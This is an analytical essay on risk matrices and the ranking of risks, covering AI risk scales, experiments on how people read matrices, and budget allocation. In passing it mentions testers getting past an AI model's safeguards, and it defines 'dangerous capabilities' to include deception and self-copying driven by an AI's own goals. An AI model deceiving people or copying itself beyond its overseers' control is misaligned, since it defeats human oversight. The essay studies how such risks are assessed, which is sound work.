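| HSL-3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Hurricane Katrina |
| HSL-4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | The Iraq War |
| HSL-5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | The Second World War |
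| HSL-6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people can't earn a living | A third world war |

The first three rows treat one death as equivalent to about $10 million of damage or 300 people losing work for a year. Any scale that covers several kinds of harm needs such exchange rates, and here critics can see and dispute them. Two entries are probably misprints, because at the same rates HSL-4 should start at $400 billion of damage and HSL-5 at about a billion people out of work. Other comparisons, such as placing Brexit at the same level as the Iraq War, are harder to check.

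The steps between severity bands grow from twentyfold to about 140-fold, rather than staying at tenfold. Wisakanto and colleagues derived the bands' upper ends by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it), starting with 21. The first three are 21, 21 × 34 = 714 and 714 × 55 = 39,270, which they rounded to 20, 700 and 40,000. They chose this method because, they say, harms from AI can cascade through society, and they started at 21 to get practical numbers.

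The likelihood levels, by contrast, are ten times apart. The table below gives the risk level for each combination.

| Likelihood level | Probability | HSL-1 | HSL-2 | HSL-3 | HSL-4 | HSL-5 | HSL-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 to 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
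| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

LL-0 is for events that are provably impossible or have a probability below 1 in a trillion. No level covers a probability of 1 in a billion.

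To help assessors picture the bands, Wisakanto and colleagues add everyday examples, from rolling a six (LL-8) to winning a major lottery with one ticket (LL-1). Some of them are in the wrong band. Rolling a double six three times in a row is listed under LL-6, but its probability is 1 in 46,656, which belongs in LL-4. Two poker hands also seem to be swapped, with four of a kind (1 in 4,165) listed under LL-4 and a straight flush (about 1 in 70,000) under LL-5. An assessor who rated a risk LL-6 because it seemed about as likely as the three double sixes would overstate its probability by a factor of at least 47. Still, these mistakes are easy to find and correct because the levels have numbers.

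### Placing a risk in the AI table

Suppose an assessor considers the chance that, in the next five years, attackers will use a certain AI model to cut off a region's electricity for several days in winter. She splits the scenario into steps. She puts the chance that the model can find and exploit flaws in the grid's control software at 50%, the chance that someone then uses it for this purpose at 10%, and the chance that such an attack causes a long blackout at 4%. The probability of the whole scenario is

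0.5 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.002,

or 1 in 500, which is LL-6. She expects about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of damage, which is HSL-3, so the risk level is 5.

Splitting the scenario into steps makes it easier to use evidence. If testers got past the model's safeguards in 30% of their attempts, the assessor could record that as partial support for one of her steps. But errors in the estimates also multiply. If each of her three estimates were three times too high, the result would be 27 times too high, which is more than a whole band.

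The final rating also depends on who else is on the team. A colleague who estimates the last step at 25% gets 1 in 80, which is LL-7 and risk level 6. Under the method, the two compare their reasons, and if they still disagree, the team uses the highest estimate. This protects against underestimating a risk, but it distorts the ranking because the risks that experts disagree about most move up furthest.

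The expected harm in the assessor's example is 4 deaths. Other risks in the same cell could have expected harms from 0.7 to 400 deaths, nearly a 600-fold range. One step on either scale usually changes the risk level by one, even though a step in severity represents a far larger change than a step in likelihood. As a result, the table often gives too little weight to the worst outcomes. A 1 in 5 chance of 5,000 deaths gets level 7, while a 1 in 2,000 chance of 20 million deaths gets level 6, although its expected harm is ten times as large. Extra concern about disasters can't justify this ordering, because such concern would raise the second risk even higher.

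The table is guaranteed to rank two risks correctly by expected deaths only if they are at least four levels apart. With tenfold bands on both axes, two levels were enough. For example, a 12% chance of 800 deaths gets level 7 and a 1 in 11,000 chance of 3 million deaths gets level 4, although the second risk has more expected deaths (273, compared with 96). These flaws come from this particular table rather than from the use of bands, and tenfold severity levels would remove most of them. It is unknown whether independent teams would reach similar ratings. Wisakanto and colleagues revised their workbook after expert feedback but left studies of its consistency for future work.

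### How people read a matrix

Numerical bands help only if readers remember them. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested this in two randomised experiments modelled on the UK National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible national emergencies. The register's 2017 edition had an ordinal impact scale and five likelihood bands, each about five times as high as the last: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%.

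The 1,426 people in the first experiment matched the UK population by age and sex. Each saw hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph. They then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks. For one question, they read about a local government's flood defences and had to pick the risk whose likelihood had fallen the most. Moving one cell down from 5–25% is a much larger reduction than moving one cell down from 0.2–1%, but the two moves look the same on a standard matrix.

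People did badly with every format. The average score was 7.6 for the standard matrix, 7.2 for square cells, 7.8 for growing cells and 7.2 for text. Only growing cells led to significantly better scores than text, and the difference was tiny.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Some people saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times as large as the last. They also varied whether the levels were explained in a separate key or on the axes (or, for the text format, in the sentences). The table shows average scores out of 18.

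| Labels | Explanation | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.9 | 11.1 | 9.2 |

The labels made by far the largest difference, raising the average from 7.6 to 10.4. One set of questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and people with the new labels could read those answers off the axis. The improvement remained when the researchers left those questions out.

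A leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu, *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, reports that people got 11 of 18 questions right with the redesigned matrix and 7 with the usual kind. It says that the redesign had both new scales and growing cells, and that the UK's 2020 register used the new shape. The shape probably contributed little to the improvement, because people scored 10.9 with the standard matrix when it had the new labels and the explanation on the axes, almost the same as with the growing cells. They scored 10.9 even with the text when it had the new labels and a separate key.

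The finding supports the reformers' claim that people compare risks better when they can see the size of the steps. But the participants were members of the public who looked at one or two risks at a time, and most had never used a matrix. The experiments also tested people who read ratings, not experts who give them. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that numbers like 625 could make a rough assessment look precise. This is a serious problem for the register's impact scale, since the labels turn a ranking into ratios that nobody has estimated.

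Colour can mislead readers too. Sutherland and Protopopescu report that, in studies Proto and colleagues published in 2023, people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and those who were good with numbers were the most likely to show this bias. A manager with this bias might pay to cut a probability from 1.1% to 0.9% because the cell turns from yellow to green, but pass over a cut from 9% to 1.1% because the cell stays yellow. Sutherland and Protopopescu advise leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

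### Bands still have edges

Numerical bands show where the boundary between levels is, but they don't remove the jump there. Mike Barwise, a risk consultant writing for BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, objects that tenfold bands are much too wide. Losses of $12,000 and $95,000 fall in the same band, although they could affect a business very differently. Risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100.

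A factor of 100 is the extreme case. If risks are evenly spread within a cell on the logarithmic scale, half of all pairs differ by a factor of less than about 2.5, and only one pair in twelve differs by more than a factor of ten. Designers can also use narrower bands. Fivefold bands on both axes reduce the range within a cell to a factor of 25, and roughly threefold bands reduce it to a factor of ten. Narrower bands are worthwhile only if the experts using them can tell the levels apart.

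Barwise also points out that five tenfold levels on each axis cover a ten-billion-fold range of risk, whereas few organisations can manage a range wider than 10,000 to one. The others would leave most of the matrix unused, so narrower bands would suit them better. But a list of AI risks that runs from a car crash to a global catastrophe needs a wide range. Barwise would prefer a linear likelihood scale from 0% to 100%, which works if people write down the percentage. If they divide the scale into levels, rare accidents again fall together into the lowest one.

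The ends of a scale cause more trouble than the edges in the middle. The lowest band in the UK register has no lower limit, so floods with probabilities of 1 in 600 and 1 in 60 million get the same level. Duijm's *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015) suggests plotting each risk as a point on a diagram with continuous scales, which have no edges. This is less convenient than using levels, because someone must supply a number for each risk.

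### A single worst case hides the other outcomes

The UK register rates the "reasonable worst-case scenario" of each risk. Suppose two rivers each have a 1% chance of a flood that would kill 500 people. The first river never floods less severely, but the second also has a 20% chance of a flood that would kill 50. Both get the same rating, yet the expected harm is 5 deaths for the first river and

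(0.01 × 500) + (0.2 × 50) = 15 deaths

for the second. Better bands can't correct this, because the missing outcomes never enter the matrix.

Wisakanto and colleagues partly deal with the problem by letting assessors give a scenario several combinations of severity and likelihood, which is a step towards spreading probability over all the severity levels. However, their summary shows only the highest risk level for each group of items, so a group with ten scenarios at level 5 looks the same as a group with one. To tell them apart, readers need a separate table that counts the scenarios in each cell.

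A single entry also leaves out the expert's own uncertainty. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (2016) reviews ways of drawing uncertainty on such charts and notes that the topic has received little scientific attention. With numerical axes, an assessor can at least draw a bar across several bands instead of a dot in one. Readers can then see how wide the range is, which they can't do with a bar from "unlikely" to "likely" on an ordinal scale, because it has no definite length.

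### A band is already a rough number

An expert who chooses the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 has given a cardinal estimate, with a midpoint of about 1 in 300 on a logarithmic scale. Reformers therefore can't defend their matrix by saying that experts can't give numbers. An expert who can't tell 1 in 500 from 1 in 50,000 has no basis for choosing a numerical band.

Banded levels save time, because choosing one of eight printed ranges is quicker than working out one's own. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that broad bands also avoid the false precision of exact probabilities for events that have never happened. Krisper, however, concludes that organisations should avoid matrices altogether and use fully quantitative methods.

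Experts may still treat the levels as words. Someone who picks LL-6 because it sounds like "moderately likely", without considering its range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, has made an ordinal rating, and the arithmetic of the bands doesn't apply to it. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that assessors may anchor on the predefined categories and examples. An organisation can reduce both problems by asking experts for their lowest and highest plausible probabilities before showing them the scale, and then assigning the levels itself. An answer of "between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50" would become a bar across three bands, from LL-5 to LL-7.

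## Whether a ranking of risks shows where to act first

A team that has ranked its risks correctly, with levels or with numbers, still has to decide what to spend money on. Many organisations start at the top of the list. Pickering and Cowley include ranking risks and proposing actions from the ranking among the ordinary uses of a risk matrix. People who prefer numbers often do the same. In the 1980s, staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the threats the agency was responsible for and found that it allocated its resources according to public worries rather than what staff saw as the largest risks. The agency's leaders then made such comparisons central to setting priorities, as Hammitt recounts in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*.

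### The largest risk and the best purchase

Take an organisation with a budget of 10 and three risks.

| Risk | Expected harm | Cost of the fix | Share of harm removed | Harm removed | Harm removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 20% | 20 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 80% | 32 | 6.4 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 80% | 24 | 4.8 |

Starting with the largest risk, A, uses the whole budget and removes 20 units of harm. Spending the same budget on B and C removes 56. The risks are already ranked correctly, so neither better estimates of their size nor a matrix free of rank reversals would help.

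Hammitt therefore recommends that an organisation trying to reduce risk as much as possible rank actions instead of risks, according to how much harm the next dollar spent on each would remove. Once the organisation has fixed B, only 8 units of harm remain there, and removing them might be expensive. How finely a team divides its risks also matters less when it ranks actions, because a filter removes the same harm per dollar whether air pollution is one entry on the list or several.

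Timing can change the order too. Suppose the harms in the table are yearly, and the organisation gets 5 this year and 5 in each later year. It would normally fix B first, because a year's delay adds 32 in harm for B and 24 for C. But if the price of C's fix will double next year, the organisation should start with C. Fixing B a year late adds 32 in harm, whereas starting with B would mean saving up for C's fix, and that two-year delay would add 48.

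### Fifty-two projects in Iowa

Akbari and MacKenzie (2025), in *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events*, worked through a choice of this kind for the state of Iowa. They estimated the yearly probability and the consequences of 16 hazards, and put a dollar value on each kind of harm, such as $11.6 million per death. They then used a computer to search 52 projects for the set that would reduce expected losses the most within a given budget.

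A pandemic is by far the largest risk. Its probability is only about 1% a year, but it accounts for about $6.7 billion of the $7.6 billion in expected yearly losses. Floods account for about $210 million. Yet none of the 52 projects is aimed specifically at pandemics, though four general ones, such as training for local communities, would slightly reduce the harm from all 16 hazards. The best set of projects at every budget included a $24,000 project to protect sewage pumping stations from floods.

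The size of a risk still affected which projects were selected. At a budget of $600,000, two of the four selected projects were general ones, which are valuable mainly because even a small percentage cut in pandemic losses is worth a lot. The size of a risk also limits how much any project can save. By Akbari and MacKenzie's figures, severe wildfires cost Iowa about $170,000 a year on average, so a $1.8 million wildfire project would take more than ten years to pay for itself even if it prevented every fire. That project was in the best set only when the budget was large enough to fund every project.

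The estimates of how well each project works are much less reliable. Iowa's emergency plan gave the projects letter grades from A to D, which are ordinal ratings. Akbari and MacKenzie had to convert the grades to numbers, and they say they chose the conversion arbitrarily. In most cases, they took an A to mean that a project removes 20% of each kind of harm it addresses. If the sewage project reduced only flood damage to property, it would save about $16 million a year for $24,000, which isn't credible. The cost is probably for a single site, while the grade is for work across the state.

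Akbari and MacKenzie tried three other conversions and expect 70–80% of the selected projects to stay the same if the grades are right. But in all the conversions, they assume that a project's effect depends on its grade and not on how much of the work the state pays for.

### Measures that depend on one another

Working down a ranked list of actions, even one ordered by value for money, means judging each action by itself. Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that this doesn't lead to the best set of actions when their uncertain benefits are correlated, meaning that the actions tend to succeed or fail together.

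Suppose engineers think a series of accidents is equally likely to come from corrosion or from operator error. Measures X and Y would each save 20 lives if the cause is corrosion and none otherwise. Measure Z would save 18 lives if the cause is operator error and none otherwise. Each measure costs 5.

A manager with 5 to spend should buy X or Y, because each has an even chance of saving 20 people, while Z has an even chance of saving only 18. If the manager has 10 to spend, buying X and Y would save either 40 people or nobody, and buying X and Z would save either 20 or 18. A cautious manager would choose X and Z.

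No score leads to both choices. X and Y are identical, so they must get the same score. If that score is higher than Z's, the manager with 10 buys X and Y. If it is lower, the manager with 5 buys Z.

The example depends on caution, since X and Y together save slightly more people on average (20 against 19). Other links between measures matter even to someone who cares only about the average. Two alarms that detect the same gas leaks might each prevent 50 injuries alone and still prevent only 50 together. After buying one, a factory would do better to buy a measure that prevents 30 other injuries than to buy the second alarm, even though the alarm has a higher score. Conversely, an alarm and an escape route may each be useless without the other.

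What people learn from one measure can also affect the value of the next. Hammitt considers a new way of cleaning up contaminated land that either removes all the risk at every site or does nothing at any of them. Suppose it has a 50% chance of working, and the standard method reliably removes 80% of the risk. For a single site, the standard method is better. For ten similar sites, the standard method removes the equivalent of 8 sites' risk. Trying the new method at one site first removes 10 if it works and, if it fails and the standard method is used at the other nine, 7.2, for an average of 8.6. A score based only on the first site would leave out the value of what the trial shows about the others.

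Cox proposes choosing risk-reduction measures as a set, the way an investor chooses a portfolio. This requires estimates of how the measures interact, which a ranking of risks does not contain.

### Disasters that must all be avoided

Risks can also be linked, because surviving one catastrophe does people little good if they die in the next. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. The chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Improving the odds for the worse risk by five percentage points, to 9%, raises that chance to 3.6%, while improving the odds for the other by forty points, to 80%, raises it only to 3.2%.

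This partly supports starting with the largest risk, but mainly when the risks are enormous. If the chances of surviving two risks are 98% and 99%, adding a point to the first raises the overall chance by 0.99 points, and adding one to the second raises it by 0.98. Cost and effect then matter far more than which risk is larger.

People handle such problems badly. In Elga and colleagues' experiments, 2,072 members of the public divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. They spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks with the lowest chances of survival.

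Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, found what looks like the opposite mistake in nine experiments with 3,653 people. In one problem, success required two events with chances of 20% and 40%. People preferred raising the 20% by 15 points to raising the 40% by 34 points, although the second option gives a higher overall chance of success (14.8% against 14%). Managers who read about the risks in words instead of numbers also preferred to improve the less likely event.

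The tasks probably explain the difference. Dividing a budget encourages people to give everything a share, while choosing between two improvements draws attention to the weaker link. Elga and colleagues suggest offering decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk. The experiments by Lewis and colleagues partly support this, because the bias towards the weaker link disappeared when people chose between two complete gambles. But a label alone may not be enough, since the bias remained when people judged one improvement at a time with its overall effect displayed.

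### How well a simple score can do

Many risk registers consist mostly of separate problems, and for those a simple score can work well. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated independent risks with measures that didn't interact. Ranking measures by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100% of the maximum risk reduction possible for the money at all but the smallest budgets. Simpler formulas such as probability times impact achieved as little as 60% of that maximum.

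Choosing the measure that removes the most harm per unit of cost can go wrong when the budget is small, because organisations usually can't buy part of a measure. Suppose an organisation has 10 to spend, and one measure costs 6 and removes 30 units of harm while another costs 10 and removes 40. The first removes more harm per unit of cost, but buying it leaves 4 unspent and removes less harm in total. With a budget of 1,000, the leftover money would hardly matter.

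The 60% comes from Cox's simulations and isn't a lower limit. In the example with risks A, B and C, choosing by size achieves only 20/56, or 36%, of the maximum. Still, his result means that an organisation that estimates costs and effects can often get most of the benefit without a complicated optimisation. If a matrix has tenfold bands, a team can even approximate the ratio of harm removed to cost by rating costs in tenfold bands too and subtracting the cost level from the level of harm removed, which isn't possible with levels that have no bands.

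### Ties at the cut-off

Suppose a register has 24 risks, all equally cheap and easy to fix, and the budget covers six. The matrix rates two of them red and ten yellow. The two red risks are fixed first, but the matrix doesn't show which four of the ten yellow risks to fix next, which leaves 210 possible choices. The choice will depend on something other than risk, such as the order of the register or a department head's persistence.

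Choosing at random among risks with the same rating can miss the most harmful one, because a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, a problem called range compression. If one of ten yellow risks does ten times as much harm as each of the others, a random choice of four will miss it 60% of the time. Cox concluded in his 2008 paper on risk matrices that resources can't be allocated effectively on the basis of a matrix's categories.

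### Experts who rank in a circle

Even when several experts each rank the risks without ties, their combined rankings may not show which risk to act on first. Suppose three experts rank three risks, from worst to least bad, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two experts put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so whichever risk the group puts first, two of the experts think another one is worse. Averaging the ranks doesn't settle the order either, because every risk has an average rank of 2.

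If the team then drops C from the list, A beats B by two votes to one, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. If three experts ranked three risks at random, such a cycle would arise one time in 18. Shared evidence should make cycles rarer, while longer lists make them more likely.

Hammitt links the difficulty of ranking risks as a group to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting three conditions. The group ranking must follow any unanimous view, no single person may dictate the result, and the order of two options must not depend on where people rank a third.

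Cardinal estimates can solve this problem because they show how strongly the experts disagree. The next table gives estimates of yearly deaths that match the three rankings.

| | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Expert 2 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Expert 3 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Average | 43 | 20 | 20 |

Risk A comes first because Expert 1 thinks it is far worse than the others, which her ranking didn't show. But averaging assumes that one expert's 10 means the same as another's. That assumption is reasonable if the numbers are deaths, but much less so if they are severity scores out of 100, which people use in different ways.

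The largest numbers also dominate an ordinary average, as they do with small probabilities. If Expert 3 multiplied all his estimates by ten, C would overtake A in the ordinary average, but A would stay first in the geometric mean. Both averages treat the three experts as equally reliable, and Expert 1 could be wrong about A.

A ranking can also contain some cardinal information if it includes items of known size. In Hammitt's example, a group ranks the loss of 100 million acres of wetland as worse than the extinction of a songbird species, and the extinction as worse than the loss of 1 million acres. These rankings place the extinction within a hundredfold range, even though the group gave no figure for it.

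### When triage is enough

Defenders such as Talbot can reply that a matrix is only for triage and shouldn't be used to allocate money. This answers much of the criticism, and Hammitt partly supports it. He notes that ranking actions takes far more information than ranking risks, and that ranking risks is a useful shortcut if the largest risks are also the ones that a given sum reduces most. This tends to be true, for example, when it costs about the same to reduce people's exposure to each risk.

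However, a first sorting helps only if it selects the right risks. Suppose a team can study 30 of the 200 risks in its register. If the matrix puts 28 clearly above the cut-off and four close to it, rough ratings do little damage. If it rates 25 red and 80 yellow, the team has to pick the other five from 80 risks that the matrix doesn't distinguish.

How long the second look takes also matters. If it takes an afternoon per risk, the team might find time for all 105, but if it takes months of engineering analysis, most of the 80 will never get one, and their first rating is in effect the final decision.

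Rare disasters are the most dangerous risks to screen out. With the five-by-five matrix that meets Cox's conditions, a team that studied only red and yellow risks would ignore every disaster with a likelihood below 40%. Yet studying such a risk further is often well worth the cost. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people has an expected harm of 0.1 deaths a year, or $1.16 million at the value per death used for Iowa. If a $5,000 study had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a free fix that removed the risk, it would save an average of $11,600 in the first year alone. Teams that use a matrix for triage should therefore further study every risk on the top severity level, whatever its likelihood.

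Triage by size can also discard small risks that cost almost nothing to fix. A team that looked only at the higher-rated risks would leave Talbot's leaking kitchen pipe alone, although calling a plumber might be the best value for money in the register. A column recording whether each risk has an obvious cheap fix would catch such cases.

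## Ranking AI risks on ordinal scales

An AI company that wants to rank its risks has many possible harms to compare and few accident records to use as evidence. Some researchers suggest using an ordinary risk matrix. In 2025, a large expert panel combined ordinal and cardinal ratings by distributing probabilities across ordered levels of severity. The results show how much a ranking depends on what people do with the levels afterwards.

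### Matrices for AI companies

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their review was for companies that want to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide range of mental tasks. They "strongly recommend" taxonomies (organised lists of risks), the Delphi technique (experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and answer again) and risk matrices. They like matrices because they are easy to use and show clearly how risks compare. But they selected techniques that are popular in other industries and suit rare disasters, and did not look for evidence that matrices improve decisions.

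They also suggest adding a "global" level above "catastrophic", since an earlier matrix for AI counted a single death as "catastrophic", and giving severity more weight than likelihood. In their example, a global harm of middling likelihood gets the top priority, while a "major" harm of the highest likelihood gets only the second. Both changes would help at the top of the scale, but the AI disasters that people fear most may belong in the lowest likelihood row, which the example doesn't cover.

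When likelihood is too uncertain, Koessler and Schuett suggest rating vulnerability instead, which depends mostly on how good the safeguards are. A company can at least inspect its own safeguards. But two equally weak safeguards would get the same rating even if one was attacked daily and the other never, so the company still wouldn't know the expected harm.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives example levels for likelihood and severity. Likelihood level 1 is a chance below 1%, and level 5 is a chance above 90%. Severity level 1 is a mild inconvenience to the user, and level 5 starts at one death or $10 million of damage. Multiplying the two levels gives the score.

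| Risk | Likelihood level | Severity level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% chance of a million deaths | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5% chance of one death | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 95% chance of a mild inconvenience | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 95% chance of a slightly worse nuisance | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The first risk has an expected harm of 5,000 deaths, yet it scores the same as a mild inconvenience and half as much as the nuisance. Adding a "global" level 6 would raise its score only to 6, so a longer scale doesn't help much if designers still multiply the levels. The table by Wisakanto and colleagues, which uses tenfold likelihood bands, would put the same risk at level 6 of 9 and give the nuisance no level at all.

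Gipiškis and colleagues meant these levels as an illustration, and they describe methods without saying when to use them. But they placed their catalogue in the public domain so that people who write safety standards can copy text from it, and someone could easily paste the example into a standard unchanged.

### Spreading 100 points over five levels

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, combined a taxonomy of 24 AI risks with the Delphi technique. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, experts saw how others had answered and why, and could revise their answers. Experts judged the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

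For each risk, the raters divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds measures aimed specifically at AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm. The table shows three of them, from the version published by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that helped lead the study.

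| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No impact to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
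| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

These answers are partly cardinal, because the points are probabilities, but severity still comes in ordered levels.

Spreading points across severity levels keeps information that a single rating loses. Suppose an expert thinks that AI-assisted fraud will probably cost tens of millions of dollars but has a small chance of costing hundreds of billions. In an ordinary matrix, she has to pick one of these outcomes, as with the warehouse fires. With 100 points, she can put 70 on "substantial", 25 on "severe" and 5 on "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues chose the format for this reason.

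The published averages hide part of this information again. The average for "catastrophic" is 20% if every rater puts 20 points there, but also if one rater in five puts all 100 points there and the others put none. Saeri and colleagues report that raters disagreed most about the extremes, and sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so an average of 20% does not mean that most raters gave that figure.

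### Saving the experts' effort

The researchers made several design choices to avoid questions they thought experts would find too hard or too tiring. They kept five severity levels to limit what they call cognitive load, and used broad categories of risk because splitting them further would have multiplied the work.

The experts were willing to give many probabilities, however. By the study's counts, the average expert claimed knowledge of about eight risks. Each risk required ten probabilities, one for each of five levels in two scenarios, for a total of more than 80. The experts also gave 28 other ratings per risk, covering who was vulnerable to it and who was responsible for dealing with it. Even so, 214 of the 272 experts finished all three rounds.

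This is some evidence against the claim that experts refuse to put numbers on AI risks. But of the 826 people invited by the researchers or nominated by other participants, 163 completed the survey, and those who dislike giving probabilities may have been more likely to decline.

The researchers let each expert pick the risks that worried them most, up to three, instead of ranking all 24. They argued that a full ranking would be tiring and unreliable towards the bottom, and people who tried out the survey found it artificial to rank beyond the top few. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that ordering 24 risks by comparing pairs could take 80 comparisons.

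A top-three question is quick to answer, but it separates the risks poorly. Experts picked weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), dangerous capabilities (21.6%), and loss of consensus reality (21.6%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, 12.5% would have chosen each one. The gap between third and fourth place is one or two people.

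Limiting the scale to five levels left a gap. "Catastrophic" financial loss originally started at $10 billion, but pilot testers objected that this was too low, and some risks already do more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left "severe" ending at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits no level. They decided that a sixth level would add more effort than precision, which is hard to accept because it would have added only two numbers per risk to the 38 answers already requested.

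At least one rater gave a figure that falls in this gap. Commenting on discrimination by AI systems, this expert thought it would be hard to keep the damage below $20 billion a year. The scale has no level for a loss of $20 billion, but the total over the five years in the question would be $100 billion, which counts as a catastrophe.

These choices suggest what experienced survey designers expect experts to tolerate. The designers tested the survey on six people who thought aloud as they answered, but did not compare it with a version that had more levels or a full ranking.

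### What an average of levels measures

Saeri and colleagues list the five "most severe" risks by mean severity. To calculate this, they number the levels 1 to 5 and weight each number by its probability. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which the five levels have chances of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, for a mean severity of 2.55. The same figure can be written as

1 + P(minor or worse) + P(substantial or worse) + P(severe or worse) + P(catastrophic)
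= 1 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 2.55.

The mean weights all four probabilities equally, so moving one percentage point from "minor" to "negligible" lowers it by 0.01, as does moving one point from "catastrophic" to "severe". The first change prevents some injuries, while the second might prevent millions of deaths.

Consider a risk that is certain to cause substantial harm, and another with an even chance of negligible and catastrophic harm. Both have a mean severity of 3. Measured in deaths, the first kills at most 99 people, while the second has an expected harm of at least

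0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 deaths,

which is more than 5,000 times as much. A risk with a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 99% chance of negligible harm has a mean severity of only 1.04, yet its expected harm is at least 10,000 deaths.

Averaging the levels would make some sense if readers wanted the typical order of magnitude of the harm. The financial bands for levels 2, 3 and 4 each span a factor of 100, so averaging those levels is roughly like averaging exponents. But expected harm depends on the amounts themselves, and the largest amounts dominate it.

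The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* presents the 24 risks as an "interactive matrix", with mean severity on the horizontal axis and the probability of substantial or worse harm on the vertical axis. Unlike in an ordinary matrix, the vertical axis is one of the four probabilities used to calculate the horizontal axis. A risk that is high on one axis will usually be high on the other, so a position in the top right corner is weaker evidence than it looks.

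### Testing the order of the top five

The next table gives the study's figures for its five most severe risks. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, which could do harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread unintentionally. The last column shows the mean severity if the top level is numbered 10 instead of 5.

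| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Mean with top level numbered 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 4.57 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 4.32 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 4.54 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 4.37 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 4.08 |

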